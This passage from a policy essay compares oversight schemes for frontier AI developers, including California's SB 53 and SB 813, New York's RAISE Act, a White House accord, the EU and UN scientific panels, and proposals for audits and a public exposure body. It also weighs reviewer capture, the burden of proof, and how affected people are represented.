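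### Other states, the White House and the United Nations

SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (SB 315), according to Ziosi. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The state would set up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, and penalties for repeat violations could reach $3 million. An office that specialises in AI could make good use of outside evaluations, though reviewing them would not by itself make developers act on them.

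The federal government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force. Executive Order 14409 separately offers developers a government review of certain models before release.

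The accord could still give outsiders some leverage. If a company publicly promised an external audit and never had one, critics could easily cite that as bad faith. A state attorney general might even argue that the company had deceived customers, though that argument would be hard to win if the promise was vague.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has more international standing but no power over developers. The General Assembly set it up to produce assessments that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and its 40 members serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, about the Hugging Face attack. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel concluded that stopping this incident offered no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems.

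The brief listed policy options without telling any government or company which to adopt. One was "regulatory markets", in which companies buy oversight from private supervisors that governments license. A panel that only lists options has to rely on the gradual influence that Carol Weiss described.

| Reviewer or scheme | Guaranteed access | Duty to respond | Who can compel action | Follow-up checks | Who pays | Who is represented |
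|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Through the Commission | Developers must answer the Commission, which need not act on an alert | The Commission | The Commission can check and fine | The EU | Independent experts chosen by the Commission |
| SB 53 | None for outside reviewers | None to reviewers | The attorney general can seek penalties | A state office receives summaries of internal risks | The developer, if it hires a reviewer | It creates no review panel |
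| SB 813 and AB 1405 | None | None | Nobody can make a developer follow an auditor's advice | The state checks auditors, not repairs | The developer may pay | Engineers from rival companies and safety experts must join working groups |
| White House accord | None in law | None in law | Nobody | An external auditor and a board committee | Presumably the company | The president and company executives signed it |
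| UN scientific panel | None | None | Nobody | None over developers | The UN supports its work | Experts from many countries |

Of these schemes, only the EU's connects expert advice to a legal power to restrict a model.

### Auditing, an industry authority and exposure

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a more demanding kind of outside review. Auditors would use secure access to non-public information to check developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with agreed standards. They would examine the company as well as its models. Four "AI Assurance Levels" would indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest is a limited audit over a fixed period, and the highest is continuous checking that could withstand a company's attempts to deceive the auditor.

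The levels in Brundage and colleagues' proposal would make it harder to pass off a four-day test as a thorough inspection. Insurers, investors and customers could also demand a particular level before dealing with a company, which would give auditors leverage without a regulator. The proposal would mainly improve the quality of the evidence. Even a rigorous audit only produces a report, so its effect on releases would depend on whether someone required a good result before giving the company money, insurance or permission.

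The developers' own plan for a standards authority is less demanding, at least so far. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. The authority would set standards for pre-release tests and incident reports, and certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but planned to go ahead without government oversight after a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the Trump administration. The reports did not describe any enforcement powers.

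Federal law requires most American brokerage firms that deal with the public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the companies' chosen model. The authority can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. An AI authority that developers could leave at will would have trouble enforcing a costly decision. It might still help by settling on common tests, or by getting all the main rivals to accept the same costly precaution, although competition law could limit such agreements.

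As a first step, Rosenbacke and colleagues want public answers to three questions. Who inside the organisation can stop a system? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? They say an adequate answer must include a named person, a date, a number and a stop that someone has used or tested, and that a company that has never done either must admit it.

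A small independent body would judge companies' answers and publish its judgements and reasons beside each company's unedited reply. It would also keep a public list of which companies had answered. It could not inspect models, certify them or stop a release. The proposal resembles Sweden's Council on Legislation, whose judges publish opinions on bills before parliament votes. Parliament can ignore these opinions but must do so openly.

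This body could start sooner than a regulator because it needs no secret information, but its funding might be harder to arrange. No contributor could provide more than 20% of the money, so it would need at least five contributors, and some might be companies or investment funds whose answers it was judging. To protect members, the term sheet would give them fixed terms and allow only their colleagues to remove them. The body would close after two years if no laboratory or fund took part.

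Exposure works best when someone can act on what they learn, as workers apparently could in Johnson's study of safety press releases. A pension fund might refuse to invest in a company that couldn't name anyone able to stop a dangerous training run. If investors didn't care, the advisory body could do little more than embarrass the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this limit and call publication a first step, to be followed by contracts that let outside supervisors stop certain actions, and then by laws. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

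### Does review without power give developers cover?

A developer can mention its outside evaluators in a launch announcement whether or not it followed their advice. Critics worry that the public will take "independently tested" to mean that someone approved the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect their own proposal to have a similar effect, as companies publish fluent answers that nobody can check and investors conclude that the problem is under control.

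The danger arises when people think a review established more than it did. Reviewers can reduce it by publishing how long they had, what they couldn't test and which recommendations the developer refused. A contract that let them correct misleading descriptions of their work would also help. SB 813 requires California to state on its website that its auditing criteria aren't an endorsement of any AI system, though customers may never see that statement.

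The critics' argument is strongest for reviewers who can't publish, because the developer controls both the decision and the public account of their advice. A reviewer who can publish a refusal may have no power over the release but still make the advice harder to misrepresent.

### Would power spoil the reviewers?

Giving reviewers power gives developers more reason to influence them. Even without bribery, reviewers who expect to work in the industry may be reluctant to antagonize developers, who often want to hire the people qualified to inspect frontier AI. Cuéllar, who helped lead California's expert group, has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser to the Carnegie report, is now at OpenAI, and one of the report's writers has moved to the California office that receives incident reports. These moves don't show that their advice was biased, and the last may help the state understand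 the reports it receives.

Waiting periods between jobs, disclosure of interests and funding from a shared pool would reduce this risk. They would also mean fewer reviewers, at least at first. Paying reviewers well and training more of them would be a better response to that shortage than leaving review to people with even closer ties to the company.

Delay is a separate problem. California gave itself almost 16 months to design its scheme for approving auditors, and developers will release many models in that time. A reviewer with the legal power to delay releases could also hold one up for months over a minor fault. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that ends unless an independent body extends it, along with a fast right of appeal. This would limit the harm from a mistaken warning, but reviewers would need enough staff to decide each case before the stop expired.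 Otherwise, dangerous models might go back on sale.

Reviewers may also become too cautious to use the power they have. The Swiss financial regulator expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. A reviewer of AI might describe a serious danger as "worth monitoring" to avoid a fight over a recall. Europe's division of labour between the panel and the Commission should reduce that temptation somewhat. Publishing decisions not to act, with reasons, would make excessive caution easier to spot later.

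These objections are good reasons to limit a reviewer's power and monitor its use, but reviewers without power have their own reasons to soften their reports.

### Who should have to prove what?

Some critics object that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from developers, and this objection applies to reviewers with or without power. The critics think a company building something that might cause a catastrophe should have to show that it is safe. They add that evaluators may make the present arrangement look reasonable and draw money away from campaigns for stricter laws.

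An invented example shows why it matters whether release is the default. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and evaluators have a 40% chance of finding it in the four days the developer allows. If the developer may release the model unless the evaluators find something, the flawed model has a 60% chance of reaching the public. If the developer had to wait for a 20-day review with an 80% chance of finding the flaw, that chance would fall to 20%, but the developer would wait 16 days longer.

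Evaluators can reply that they didn't create the rule that, in most places, lets a company release a product unless a law forbids it. Legislators who want to change that rule will need people who know how to test models. In the United States, manufacturers didn't have to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe until Congress strengthened the law in 1962. Regulators could enforce that requirement partly because researchers had developed reliable clinical trials.

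The comparison with drugs also raises a difficulty for the critics, because no existing tests can prove that a frontier model is safe in every use. A law requiring such proof would in effect ban new models. Some critics would welcome that, but they should defend it as a ban rather than as a procedural change.

A less drastic rule would require the developer to present a detailed case for safety, give reviewers enough time to challenge it, and delay the release until they had reported their findings. The developer would carry the initial burden of proof but would not have to prove the impossible. SB 1047 moved in this direction by requiring safety assessments before release and prohibiting unreasonable risks. SB 53 kept the disclosure requirement but dropped the prohibition, so the critics' complaint about the law California enacted is fair.

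### Who speaks for affected people?

Most of these schemes give seats to experts, officials or companies. SB 813 requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency can also consult consumer, labour and civil society groups, but only "as appropriate". SB 53 reserves three seats for labour organisations and three for public-interest groups on a 14-member consortium that plans a public computing cluster, but the consortium has no role in reviewing developers' safety.

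The EU chooses its scientific panel for expertise and independence. A separate advisory forum includes civil society, but it can't issue a qualified alert. Businesses that build products on a general-purpose model have a specific right to complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. People harmed by those products have a less direct route, through national authorities. The UN panel's members come from many countries, as the Oversight Board members recommend for AI companies' panels. But a scientist's nationality doesn't make them a representative of people who have lost work or suffered from a faulty decision.

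Even the proposed exposure body reserves no seats for patients, workers or customers. Its seats go to specialists in AI safety, public health or a similar field, investment, law and a sector that uses AI, and it excludes the companies and funds under review. Rosenbacke and colleagues do ask hospitals and other users to demand answers from their suppliers, which may protect patients if their interests match the hospital's.

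Adding one member of the public to a technical panel would be a weak solution, because that person could easily lose every argument about test design. The AIDS activists gained more influence by learning the science and keeping the support of an organisation. Affected groups could have their own funding to hire technical advisers, and a right to submit evidence that reviewers must answer. They might be especially useful in choosing which harms to test for, since a panel worried about biological weapons could overlook a model that wrongly denies people medical care. California already lets anyone report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.
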